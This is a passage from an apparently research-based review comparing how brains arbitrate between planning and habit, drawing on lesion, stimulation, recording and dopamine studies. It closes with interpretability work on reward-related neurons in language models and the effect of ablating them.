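The brain signals overlapped in the lateral prefrontal cortex with those for planning and habit, but their location varied with which source was favoured. Shifts towards personal experience went with activity in the midbrain and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies higher on the side of the frontal lobe. Shifts towards advice went with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. A single all-purpose arbiter should not change location in this way. Diaconescu and colleagues also found that the signals were independent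 of players' confidence, as measured by their bets, so such signals are less likely to reflect only how sure people feel, though this evidence comes from a different task.

*An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (2014) had already proposed a broader theory, in which the prefrontal cortex evolved to estimate the reliability of every strategy it monitors and to determine when to keep using an old strategy and when to look for a new one. Planning and habit would be only two of the many strategies it could compare.

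Recordings from monkeys supply some of the detail that scans lack. In *Population-level mechanisms of model arbitration in the prefrontal cortex*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the activity of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex while monkeys worked out whether reward depended on the picture they chose or the movement they made. Single neurons and whole populations represented the relative weight of the two kinds of learning. This weight also correlated with changes in how the population encoded value. The activity of many neurons can be treated as a point in a space, with one direction for value and another for choice. When a kind of value was relevant, its direction lined up with the choice direction, so a higher value pushed activity towards choosing that option. When it was irrelevant, the two directions were at right angles, so value had no such effect.

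This gates a signal without a visible switch, and a trained network could do the same, since its activations also form directions in a space. However, the monkeys' two strategies both learn from reward, and neither is a form of planning. Arbitration between them also depends on more than the prefrontal cortex. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) found that damage to the amygdala changed the weight monkeys initially gave each strategy.

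### Stimulating the brain

Experimenters have to interfere with the frontal region to learn whether it controls the balance, but the first attempts targeted other areas. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic pulses that dampen activity in the cortex beneath them for at least 20 minutes. Twenty-five people did the two-step task on three days, after pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, to the left one, or to the top of the head as a control. Pulses on the right reduced planning compared with the control and had no significant effect on habit, but the difference between right and left was not significant. After pulses on the left, people with more working memory kept more of their planning.

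Kim and colleagues found the planner's state prediction errors in the dorsolateral region, so the pulses may well have disrupted the planner and not the arbiter. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues interpret their result this way. A disrupted planner makes less certain predictions, so a healthy arbiter should give it less control.

An attempt to boost planning at the same site failed. Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues (2014), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, passed a weak current through the scalps of 22 adults and found no effect on planning or habit. They estimated at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so the chance of missing one could have been as high as 40 per cent. They also took their stimulation settings from studies of the motor cortex, and the same current may act differently on the prefrontal cortex.

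In *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex*, Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues (2018) did target the proposed arbiter, on the right side, at the coordinates from the Lee study. Participants learned which button to press for each picture of a fruit to win another fruit. Later some of the prizes lost their value, and participants had to stop responding to the pictures that led to them. Pressing anyway counted as a slip into habit. People who had received dampening pulses made about twice as many slips as the other groups, while pulses meant to excite the region had no effect.

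The dampening pulses did not affect how well people learned the task. They also did not impair performance on a separate test in which people chose between a prize that still counted and one that did not, so people's knowledge of which button led to which prize seems to have been intact. These results fit a failure of arbitration, but they also fit a problem with stopping, because the slips test requires people to hold back a response and this part of the cortex has a well-known role in doing so. The extra slips occurred mainly on the trials that either planning or habit could control, which counts somewhat against a general failure to stop. Bogdanov and colleagues say that their task cannot assess arbitration directly.

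Dampening a planner should reduce planning, whereas dampening an arbiter should make the balance between planning and habit respond less well to circumstances, with too much habit when planning is reliable and too much planning when it is not. Weissengruber and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They applied excitatory and inhibitory currents over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier brain scans had linked to the reliability of both planning and habit. The two currents shifted control in opposite directions. Stimulation also changed how often dominance switched between the two systems, and both effects depended on whether the task favoured planning or habit.

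A current that only strengthened or weakened the planner could produce the opposite shifts. The change in switching is better evidence because it concerns how the balance responds over time. But currents through the scalp spread widely and may also have reached parts of the planner.

A brain region that affects both kinds of control is not necessarily an arbiter. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) reports that magnetic stimulation of the left premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, made people more accurate at both performing trained responses and overriding them. The premotor cortex could have this effect by preparing whichever movement is selected, without weighing one system against the other.

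### Reliability or payoff

The main alternative to the reliability account is the cost-benefit account described earlier, from *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017). People plan more when rewards are larger, and this is harder to explain by summed control than the shift to habit in unpredictable blocks. Under summed control, making a reward five times larger should strengthen both the planner's and the habit system's preferences and leave the balance between them roughly unchanged.

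Kim and colleagues tested whether the effort of planning affects the balance between planning and habit by giving people more options. With four options, people planned more, although the researchers had expected the extra load to push them towards habit. People fell back on habit only when the outcomes were unpredictable as well. Perhaps they found the extra effort worthwhile as long as planning could still predict something. But extra options also make habit less reliable, because each option gets less practice, so comparing reliabilities alone might produce some of the same shift. The reliability signal in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex was weaker with four options, which suggests that activity there does not reflect reliability alone.

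Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, treats reliability as one input to a cost-benefit calculation, in which the brain estimates the value of following each system from its accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. The brain then follows the system with the higher value. This would solve a problem with adding the systems' preferences together. If a planner values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system has learned only a tendency to choose B, there is no obvious way to add that tendency to the planner's values, but the brain can still learn which system is better to follow.

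A transformer trained end to end may lack one of the reasons a brain has for an arbiter. Training adjusts all the transformer's parts to contribute to the same output scores, so a planner and a heuristic within it would already score options in a common unit.

Sripada also describes three points at which arbitration could take place. The brain might let both systems produce a recommendation and then select one, select a system first and run only that one, or start both and act on the first answer to pass a quality check. Sripada writes that further experiments are needed to find out which arrangement operates where. Selecting a system first most clearly saves effort, because the planner need not start. Kim and colleagues assume in their model that the planner keeps calculating throughout. They saw no sign in people's choices that it ever stopped, although they suspect that it eventually would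 in everyday life. If a planner does keep running while habit is in control, detecting planning in a brain or a network does not show whether the planner determines the next action.

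## Lesions in rats and monkeys: whether planning and habit occupy separate tissue

Lesions can show whether planning depends on a brain region, which brain scans cannot, because an experimenter damages a small area and observes what the animal can no longer do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from rats, mice and monkeys, and the rat studies are the main reason to believe that a brain's planner and heuristics can be removed separately.

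### The devaluation test

A planned lever press looks the same as a habitual one. The experiments on overtrained rats described earlier used outcome devaluation to tell them apart, making the food unappealing and then testing whether the rat still pressed for it. A rat that is planning presses less, while a rat acting from habit presses as much as before.

Experimenters can devalue a food by letting the rat eat its fill of it, which leaves other foods appealing, or by making the rat ill after eating it. The lever delivers nothing during the test, because getting the unwanted food after each press would weaken even a habit.

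But a rat that keeps pressing after the food is devalued may not be acting from habit. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a French thesis on rats, found that devaluing the food outside the training context had no effect on pressing. Such a rat might be planning with out-of-date information about the food. Experimenters therefore need some other sign that the devaluation worked.

### Two areas of frontal cortex

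The best-known lesion experiment of this kind, done at Cardiff University in 2003, compared the prelimbic cortex with the infralimbic cortex just below it, both in the middle of the rat's frontal lobe. The researchers destroyed one area or the other with a toxin, or performed sham surgery that left the brain intact. After checking where the damage lay, they kept ten rats with prelimbic lesions, seven with infralimbic lesions and ten with sham surgery.

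Each rat learned to press two levers, one in each of two chambers that were easy to tell apart. Rats earned about 500 rewards from one lever over 20 sessions and 50 from the other over five. One lever delivered food pellets and the other delivered sugar solution. The rats then had an hour to eat as much as they liked of one food, followed by 15 minutes with each lever. The researchers later repeated the test with the other food.

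| Group | Lever with little training | Lever with long training |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | Pressed less for the devalued food | Kept pressing |
| Prelimbic damage | Kept pressing | Kept pressing |
| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less for the devalued food | Pressed less for the devalued food |

Intact rats showed the usual shift to habit with practice. Rats without a prelimbic cortex acted from habit from the start, and rats without an infralimbic cortex kept planning. All three groups had learned to press at similar rates, and all refused the food they had just eaten, so the lesions had not simply made the rats clumsy or indifferent to being full. The statistical evidence is modest, though, because the test of whether a lesion's effect depended on the amount of training only just reached the 5 per cent significance threshold.

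### Two parts of the striatum

The striatum, beneath the cortex, shows a similar division. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on a schedule that tends to produce habits, then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with illness. Intact rats kept pressing. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum (the upper, outer part) pressed less, as if planning had taken over. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum (the upper, inner part) did not have this effect.

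This experiment could not show that the dorsomedial striatum supports planning, because the intact rats were already acting from habit. In 2005 the same laboratory used training that kept intact rats planning, and found that rats with damage to the rear of this region were insensitive to devaluation.

### What a double dissociation establishes

In a double dissociation, damage to one area removes one ability and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. Either result alone would be much weaker evidence. If damage only ever removed planning, planning might just be more demanding than habit and so the first to suffer from any injury. The infralimbic and dorsolateral lesions rule this out because they remove habit and leave planning.

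A double dissociation does not show that planning and habit occupy separate tissue, because lesions to two areas can have opposite effects on behaviour even when both areas serve both strategies. Suppose that planning contributes 4 log-odds against pressing a devalued lever, habit contributes 4 in favour, and the two add. The intact rat presses half the time. Now suppose that area X supplies 70 per cent of planning's contribution and 30 per cent of habit's, and that area Y supplies the rest. Without X, planning contributes 1.2 and habit 2.8, so the rat presses 83 per cent of the time. Without Y, the two contributions are swapped, and the rat presses 17 per cent of the time.

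The Cardiff results also do not show that habits are stored in the infralimbic cortex, and the researchers thought this unlikely. They placed habit learning in the striatum and suggested that the infralimbic cortex lets habits override planning, perhaps by inhibiting the prelimbic cortex. If so, the infralimbic cortex is closer to an arbiter than to a store of habits, and the experiment separated planning from a mechanism that overrides it.

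A mouse experiment in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (Barker, Glen and colleagues, 2018) supports this reading. Using light to silence the infralimbic cortex just as habitual mice pressed a lever made them sensitive again to a change in the link between pressing and reward. A lesion made before training might prevent a habit from forming, but these mice already had the habit, so their capacity for goal-directed action must have survived its formation. The infralimbic cortex also carried information about outcomes while the mice were acting in a goal-directed way and lost it when they acted from habit, so it was not purely a habit area.

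*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that these two regions had opposing roles when rats learned a sequence of actions, but that damage to the prelimbic or infralimbic cortex did not affect learning. If habits are stored action sequences, as Dezfouli and Balleine propose, the lack of effect from cortical damage also suggests that the infralimbic cortex influences when a habit is used more than how it is formed.

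The timing of the damage matters for the comparison with networks. The Cardiff rats had surgery before they first saw a lever, so the prelimbic cortex may have been necessary for learning to plan in the task, for planning during the test, or for both. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* separated learning from performance by switching the area off temporarily, and found that its role in acquiring goal-directed behaviour was crucial but brief. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) also describe its role as transient in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*. The Cardiff lesions are more like training a network with a part missing than like the usual network ablation, which is done after training to test what the finished system uses, as with the planning units of the Sokoban network described later.

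Planning also depends on areas outside the classic pairs. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, intact mice planned in one chamber and acted from habit in another with a different reward schedule. Mice with premotor damage acted from habit in both. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who had specific difficulty adjusting their behaviour when a goal changed.

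Whether a rat appears to have lost the ability to plan may also depend on the test. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) damaged the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes both areas in the Cardiff study, and found that it was not critical for adjusting to a change in the relationship between an action and its reward.

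### Monkeys with damage to the amygdala

Lesions can also help locate arbitration. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reanalysed the choices of monkeys with damage to the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, or to the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. A monkey could learn which picture brought a reward or which side of the screen did. Both strategies are model-free, so, as in the monkey recordings described earlier, the arbitration was not between planning and habit.

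In each block of 80 trials, a monkey saw two new pictures, one on the left and one on the right, and chose by looking at one of them. The better option gave juice on 80, 70 or 60 per cent of trials, and the other on 20, 30 or 40 per cent. These reward rates swapped without warning between trials 30 and 50. In the first task, the picture always determined which option was better. In the second, the picture determined it in some blocks and the side in others, and the monkey had no cue to which kind of block it was in. The first task had four intact monkeys, four with amygdala damage and three with damage to the ventral striatum. The second had six intact monkeys and the same number with each kind of damage as the first.

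The table gives the estimated drop in how often monkeys chose the better option, in percentage points compared with intact monkeys.

| Task | Amygdala damage | Ventral striatum damage |
|---|---|---|
| Picture always matters | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Mixed task, picture blocks | 10.5 | 20.9 |
| Mixed task, side blocks | 7.0 | 3.7 (not significant) |

The ventral striatum results suggest trouble with learning about pictures. The amygdala results are harder to explain that way, since the same damage also hurt performance in blocks where the pictures were irrelevant. The researchers therefore fitted models in which an arbiter sets the balance between the two strategies. In the best one, the value of an option is

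ρω × value of the picture + (1 − ρ)(1 − ω) × value of the side

Here ω is the arbiter's weight on pictures, which changes from trial to trial. The other parameter, ρ, is fixed for each monkey and measures how strong its picture signals are to begin with. Dividing the picture's share by the total gives the effective weight on pictures:

ρω / (ρω + (1 − ρ)(1 − ω))

The two kinds of damage affected different parameters. Monkeys with ventral striatum damage had a lower ρ. Those with amygdala damage started blocks of the mixed task with a lower ω, about 0.18 compared with 0.37 in intact monkeys. Intact monkeys moved the weight faster towards the strategy that suited the block than away from it. In the mixed task, monkeys with amygdala damage showed no significant difference between the two speeds.

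A single measurement of the balance could not distinguish these problems. The effective weight on pictures is 0.28 when ω is 0.37 and ρ is 0.4, and also when ω is 0.28 and ρ is 0.5. One monkey would have weak picture signals and the other an arbiter biased against pictures, but both would start the block with the same balance. A researcher has to track how the weight changes to tell them apart.

Models in which the weight between strategies could change fitted the choices better than models with a fixed weight, even in monkeys with amygdala damage. The researchers conclude that the amygdala is "not required for arbitration per se". They think it sets or retains the initial balance between strategies and makes choices more sensitive to value.

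They also found that the best-fitting measure of reliability in the monkeys was value, with the weight moving towards whichever strategy gave the chosen option the higher value. The prefrontal signal described earlier instead reflects reliability calculated from the size of prediction errors, whatever their sign. Suppose the picture strategy correctly gives a picture a value of 0.8 and the side strategy gives its side 0.5. When the picture is not rewarded, the picture strategy makes the larger error, 0.8 against 0.5, and an arbiter that uses error size shifts the weight the wrong way. Over many trials the picture strategy's errors are still smaller, at 0.32 on average against 0.5. But for a picture that is rewarded 60 per cent of the time, the average errors are almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.5, while the values, 0.6 and 0.5, are easier to tell apart. The drawback of using value is that a strategy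 that overestimates its options gains influence until its estimates come down.

The groups were small. The same three monkeys with ventral striatum damage did both tasks, starting with the picture task, but each task used different monkeys with amygdala damage. Individual differences or earlier practice may therefore explain some of the reversal between the two kinds of damage.

### The basal ganglia as a selector

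An older theory puts selection in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that includes the striatum. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, propose that these structures evolved as a central device for resolving conflicts, over both movement and thought, between the many systems that share an animal's body. For example, hunger, thirst and fear may require different movements at once.

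Redgrave and colleagues argue that a central selector reduces the number of connections needed when there are many systems. If every system inhibits every other directly, n systems need n(n − 1) connections. If each has one connection to a central selector and one back, they need 2n. For three systems both arrangements need six, but for ten the totals are 90 and 20. Adding an eleventh takes 20 more connections in the first arrangement and two in the second. They also argue that a separate selector makes it easier for evolution to change one behaviour without disrupting how the animal switches between the others.

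A good selector also needs some persistence. Without it, an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty might take one bite, feel slightly more thirsty than hungry, walk to the water, take one sip and walk back. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that positive feedback can prevent this by temporarily strengthening the selected behaviour.

The wiring argument applies poorly to transformers. Their parts share one residual stream, so a new strategy doesn't need a separate connection to each competing strategy. Gradient descent also adjusts every part at once, so being able to change one part alone is much less useful. Brains don't always have a central selector either. Redgrave and colleagues point to invertebrate circuits that switch between behaviours without a component dedicated to switching, and they expect some vertebrate circuits to do the same.

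The anatomy of the basal ganglia fits well with a role in selecting movements. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, explain that the output neurons of the basal ganglia are active even at rest and inhibit movement centres in the brainstem. Neurons in the striatum release a movement by inhibiting the output neurons that block it. A second pathway through the basal ganglia suppresses movement.

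The arrangement is also very old. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors split from the main vertebrate line about 560 million years ago, yet their basal ganglia have the same main parts, connections and chemical transmitters as those of mammals. In both lampreys and rodents, signals to the striatum from the cortex (or its lamprey counterpart) get stronger with repetition, while those from the thalamus get weaker. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (2024) also concludes that vertebrates share the basic organisation of the forebrain's motor system.

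Conservation is good evidence that the circuit does something important, but it does not show how the circuit selects behaviour. Grillner and colleagues write that the mechanisms giving one behaviour priority over another are not yet understood. Surgeons sometimes treat Parkinson's disease by damaging, on one side of the brain, the pathway that carries basal ganglia output back to the cortex. This reduces tremor, and Grillner and colleagues find it remarkable that no cognitive or emotional symptoms are reported. The lack of reported symptoms fits poorly with the idea that the basal ganglia select thoughts.

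A selector of movements is also different from an arbiter between planning and habit. If planning favours turning left and habit favours turning right, the basal ganglia might compare the total support for each turn, regardless of which system it came from. This would be summed control, even if the basal ganglia selected the better-supported turn very reliably.

### Planning signals in the striatum

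If planning and habit occupied separate tissue, neurons in each area should behave like one system or the other. In the human scans described earlier, Daw, Gershman and colleagues found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both planning and habit, which casts doubt on this separation. Tanaka, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable functions of reward inference in the lateral prefrontal cortex*, review recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which separate the two systems no more clearly.

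In these experiments, monkeys learned two chains of pictures, A1→B1→C1 and A2→B2→C2. At the start of each block, the researchers showed them whether C1 or C2 now led to the larger reward, 0.4 ml of water instead of 0.2, and then presented A1 or A2. A planner can follow the chain from A1 to C1 and predict the reward immediately. A habit system can predict it only after the new reward has followed A1 at least once. Neurons in both the lateral prefrontal cortex and the striatum distinguished the large reward from the small one on the first trial.

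The striatal activity that looked like planning could have come from memory, because the monkeys had practised both arrangements many times. They could have memorised that A1 leads to the larger reward whenever C1 does, and recalling this requires no search through the chain. The researchers therefore taught the monkeys to associate 924 new pictures with B1 or B2, without pairing the pictures with unequal rewards during that training. When a new picture first appeared at the start of a chain, prefrontal neurons predicted the right reward and striatal neurons did not.

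Striatal neurons still did more than a simple habit system could. New pictures came in pairs, and once the monkey had seen what one picture led to, striatal neurons predicted the reward for the other, even though that reward had never followed it. They could have done this by elimination, since if one picture leads to the large reward, its partner must lead to the small one. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that prefrontal neurons can use abstract categories, such as all the pictures that lead to B1, whereas striatal neurons code individual associations between pictures and rewards. This difference does not match the distinction between planning and habit.

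In rats, planning and habit each depend on parts of both the cortex and the striatum, so the lesions also suggest that it is wrong to assign planning to the cortex and habit to the striatum. Lesion evidence supports the claim that damage can separate planning from habit, at least in simple tasks, but not that each uses its own tissue exclusively. A network in which the same units serve both a planner and heuristics would therefore not differ from a brain on that ground alone. A closer match to the rat experiments would be a pair of ablations, one that abolishes planning and spares the heuristics and one that does the reverse, even if many of the units removed contribute to both.

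## Dopamine in the striatum and reward-related neurons in language models

A change in the level of a neuromodulator such as dopamine or noradrenaline might shift a brain's control between planning and habit without a dedicated circuit. Researchers have also found units in language models that they call "dopamine neurons". How closely these units resemble the brain's neuromodulators depends on how each signal affects its own system.

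### Teaching, gain and reporting

A neuromodulator can have at least three roles. It can drive learning by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, and this change outlasts the signal and affects later behaviour. It can set gain, which is how strongly neurons respond to their current inputs. Its level can also track a quantity, such as how much better an outcome was than expected, whether or not anything else in the brain uses that information.

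Dopamine can carry information, drive learning and set gain, but each role needs its own evidence. A recording can show only that the signal carries information. To show that it drives learning, experimenters have to alter the signal and find a change in later choices, and to show that it sets gain, they have to find a change in the current choice.

Even a signal that sets gain may not arbitrate. Suppose a neuromodulator multiplies both of the driver's preferences at the junction by the same gain, g:

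P(A) = s(g(2 − h))

In the strange town, where the heuristic's margin h is 0.5, P(A) is 0.82. It rises to 0.95 if the gain doubles and falls to 0.68 if the gain halves. For the driver who has moved house, h is 6 and P(A) is 0.02. Halving the gain raises this only to 0.12, and no positive gain raises it above one half. Changing a shared gain makes choices more or less consistent but doesn't change which strategy prevails. To arbitrate, the neuromodulator would have to affect the planner and the heuristic differently, perhaps because their neurons have different receptors.

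### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

The best-known dopamine signal is the reward prediction error, which represents the difference between received and expected reward and drives learning. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end, appears to carry a different error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied this signal in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Their mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went left or right for water depending on the sound.

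An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action:

action prediction error = 1 − predicted strength of the action taken

If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2, turning left produces an action prediction error of 0.8. A system that corrects a tenth of each error then raises the strength to 0.28, whether or not any water arrives. When the driver turns towards the old house and finds nothing there, the reward prediction error is negative and lowers the turn's stored value. The action prediction error is small because the turn is familiar, but it is still positive, so it makes the driver slightly more likely to repeat the turn.

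Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain but barely responded to water, whereas in the ventral striatum it responded strongly to water. The tail signal did not depend on movement alone, because it shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal for the same movement grew. Unexpectedly large or missing rewards had no significant effect on the tail signal.

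Mice need the tail of the striatum to learn well. Researchers destroyed it in 11 mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly than 10 control mice and reached a lower peak performance. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that project to the tail had similar effects and did not slow the mice's movements. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing synapses impaired learning when infused into the tail during training, but it did not affect mice that already knew the task. Silencing the tail altogether did impair these trained mice, so they were using what they had learned there.

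Stimulation experiments showed that the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum drives learning, and found no sign that it sets gain. The researchers used light to release dopamine there on one side of the brain, just as a mouse heard a sound that called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mouse chose that opposite side more often, but its choices were not biased on the stimulated trials themselves. When mice were in an open arena, releasing dopamine neither started nor altered their movements.

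Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may carry more than one signal. Other laboratories have found that it responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice that showed the first signal. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

### A transfer of control without an arbiter

A system that only repeats its past actions cannot learn which action earns water. Greenstreet and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with two controllers. The value-based controller learns from reward prediction errors and can learn the task alone. The value-free controller learns from action prediction errors, and alone it keeps choosing at random because both choices get equal reinforcement. Together they learn faster than the value-based controller does alone, because the value-free controller starts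 to reinforce the right choices once the mouse makes them consistently.

Expert mice rely on the tail of the striatum, so control must pass to it at some point. Earlier models used an arbiter to transfer control. Greenstreet and colleagues instead let the value-based controller's learned tendencies decay when reward prediction errors were small, and control moved to the value-free controller without an arbiter.

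Under summed control, the tail could take over from the value-based controller without anything comparing the two. In a made-up example, the value-based controller contributes 3 log-odds in favour of the correct port early in training and the tail contributes nothing, so the mouse chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time. After long training, the value-based controller contributes 0.5 and the tail 3, and the mouse chooses correctly 97 per cent of the time. Silencing the tail would have no effect early on but would later reduce accuracy to 62 per cent.

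The mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, and the effect grew consistently once the mice chose correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. This supports the transfer but not the proposed decay, because a model with an arbiter could also predict a growing effect.

Neither controller in the simulation plans, since both store tendencies and neither predicts the consequences of an action. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the two dopamine errors may train goal-directed and habitual behaviour in different parts of the striatum, but showing this would require further evidence about planning. If a planner's influence can fade in the same way, long training could move control to heuristics gradually, with no distinct switch to find.

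### Dopamine drugs, stress and planning

Drug studies test more directly whether dopamine shifts people towards planning, but a pill affects the whole brain for hours. In *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, 18 people did the two-step task once after taking L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and once after a placebo. They planned more on the drug. Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, seems to have the opposite effect. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?*, a review, describes an experiment by Sharp and colleagues in which patients off their medication planned less than healthy people, but planned more when they took it.

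As with brain stimulation, a stronger planner could produce these results without any change in arbitration. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* favours this kind of explanation, in which L-DOPA acts mainly on the prefrontal cortex and less on habits in the dorsolateral striatum.

A larger study found no overall shift in control between planning and habit. In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, 62 people took L-DOPA and a placebo on different occasions. The estimated contribution of planning was 0.26 on the drug and 0.29 on the placebo, and that of habit was 0.38 and 0.33. Neither difference was significant. However, the study found that dopamine helped people use their model of the task to infer what had led to an outcome, and that their habit system then learned from this inference. Dopamine might therefore help planning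 and habit cooperate. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that more dopamine moves control to planning, although the larger one does not refute the smaller because they used different tasks.

The theory also doesn't establish whether dopamine increases or reduces planning. *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* gave 112 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. It started from the hypothesis that blocking D2/3 dopamine receptors would increase planning by changing how the brain weighs the costs and benefits of planning.

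Dopamine drugs can also affect how people turn preferences into choices. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* found no credible evidence that L-DOPA improved learning. But men gathered less evidence before choosing when they took either L-DOPA or haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The researchers think their low dose of haloperidol raised dopamine in the striatum by blocking the receptors that normally restrain its release, so studies that use a dopamine blocker may not be testing the effects of less dopamine.

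A lower threshold acts like a lower shared gain. In the simplest models of this kind, evidence drifts from a midpoint towards one of two thresholds. With the noise set to 1, the log-odds of the better-supported choice equal the drift rate times the distance between the thresholds. Halving that distance halves every margin, just as g = 0.5 does at the junction. People then choose faster and less consistently, without favouring planning or habit.

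Stress reduces planning in some experiments, as described earlier. Gillan, Robbins and colleagues (2016), in *The role of habit in compulsivity*, point out that a habit can dominate because it has grown strong or because goal-directed control has weakened. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, the evidence they review favours weakened control. Stress could likewise weaken the planner itself, so the shift it causes is not good evidence that a chemical arbitrates between planning and habit. Noradrenaline could plausibly play that role, but it also helps to stop responses, and a failure to stop can look like a habit.

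### Value and "dopamine" neurons in language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) identifies two kinds of reward-related neurons, using "neuron" to mean a single number in the residual stream. The activity of value neurons predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and the activity of "dopamine neurons" predicts changes in its chance of doing so.

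To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a small probe on the activations of one layer. At each token, the probe estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly. Training pushed each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1 per cent of its inputs as with all of them, and Xu and colleagues call the neurons that supplied the remaining inputs value neurons.

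Before the model starts its answer, these neurons already carry some information about whether it will be correct. Across four models and two sets of questions, a question the model went on to answer correctly scored higher than one it got wrong 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Question length alone gave 62 per cent, and did better than the value neurons in the smallest model, so much of the early signal may reflect how hard a question looks. At the end of the answer, the figure for the value neurons was mostly above 80 per cent.

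To find the "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete it several times from the end of each paragraph. The proportion of correct completions estimates the chance of success at that point. If a paragraph raises this chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is 0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the activations, using only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3, and the researchers again kept the inputs with the largest weights. One neuron in the fifth layer peaked when a model found an important step and dipped when it made a mistake. The relationship was weaker overall; in one model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers.

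The signal can still help to select a model's next step. Xu and colleagues had models write four candidates for each step and used the probe to select one. Average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random selection. But a program outside the network made each selection, so the signal could accurately predict the network's success without the network using it to choose what to do next.

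### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's accuracy depends on its value neurons. They used a version of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that had been trained further with rewards for correct answers and that solved 75.2 per cent of the MATH500 problems. They set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of random neurons, neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token, and neurons selected by Wanda, a method for choosing which parts of a network to prune. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

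| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

Xu and colleagues also tried other tasks in layer 2. Accuracy fell by 40.2 percentage points on GSM8K, another mathematics test, and by 16.0 points on ARC, a science test. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another. They take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

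General damage could produce the same pattern, because errors have more chances to occur in a long solution. If the ablation added a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal error at every token, a five-token factual answer would avoid such an error 98 per cent of the time, but a 200-token solution only 37 per cent of the time. To rule this out, researchers could test the ablated model on long answers that require little reasoning, such as copying a passage, or compare reasoning and recall at equal length.

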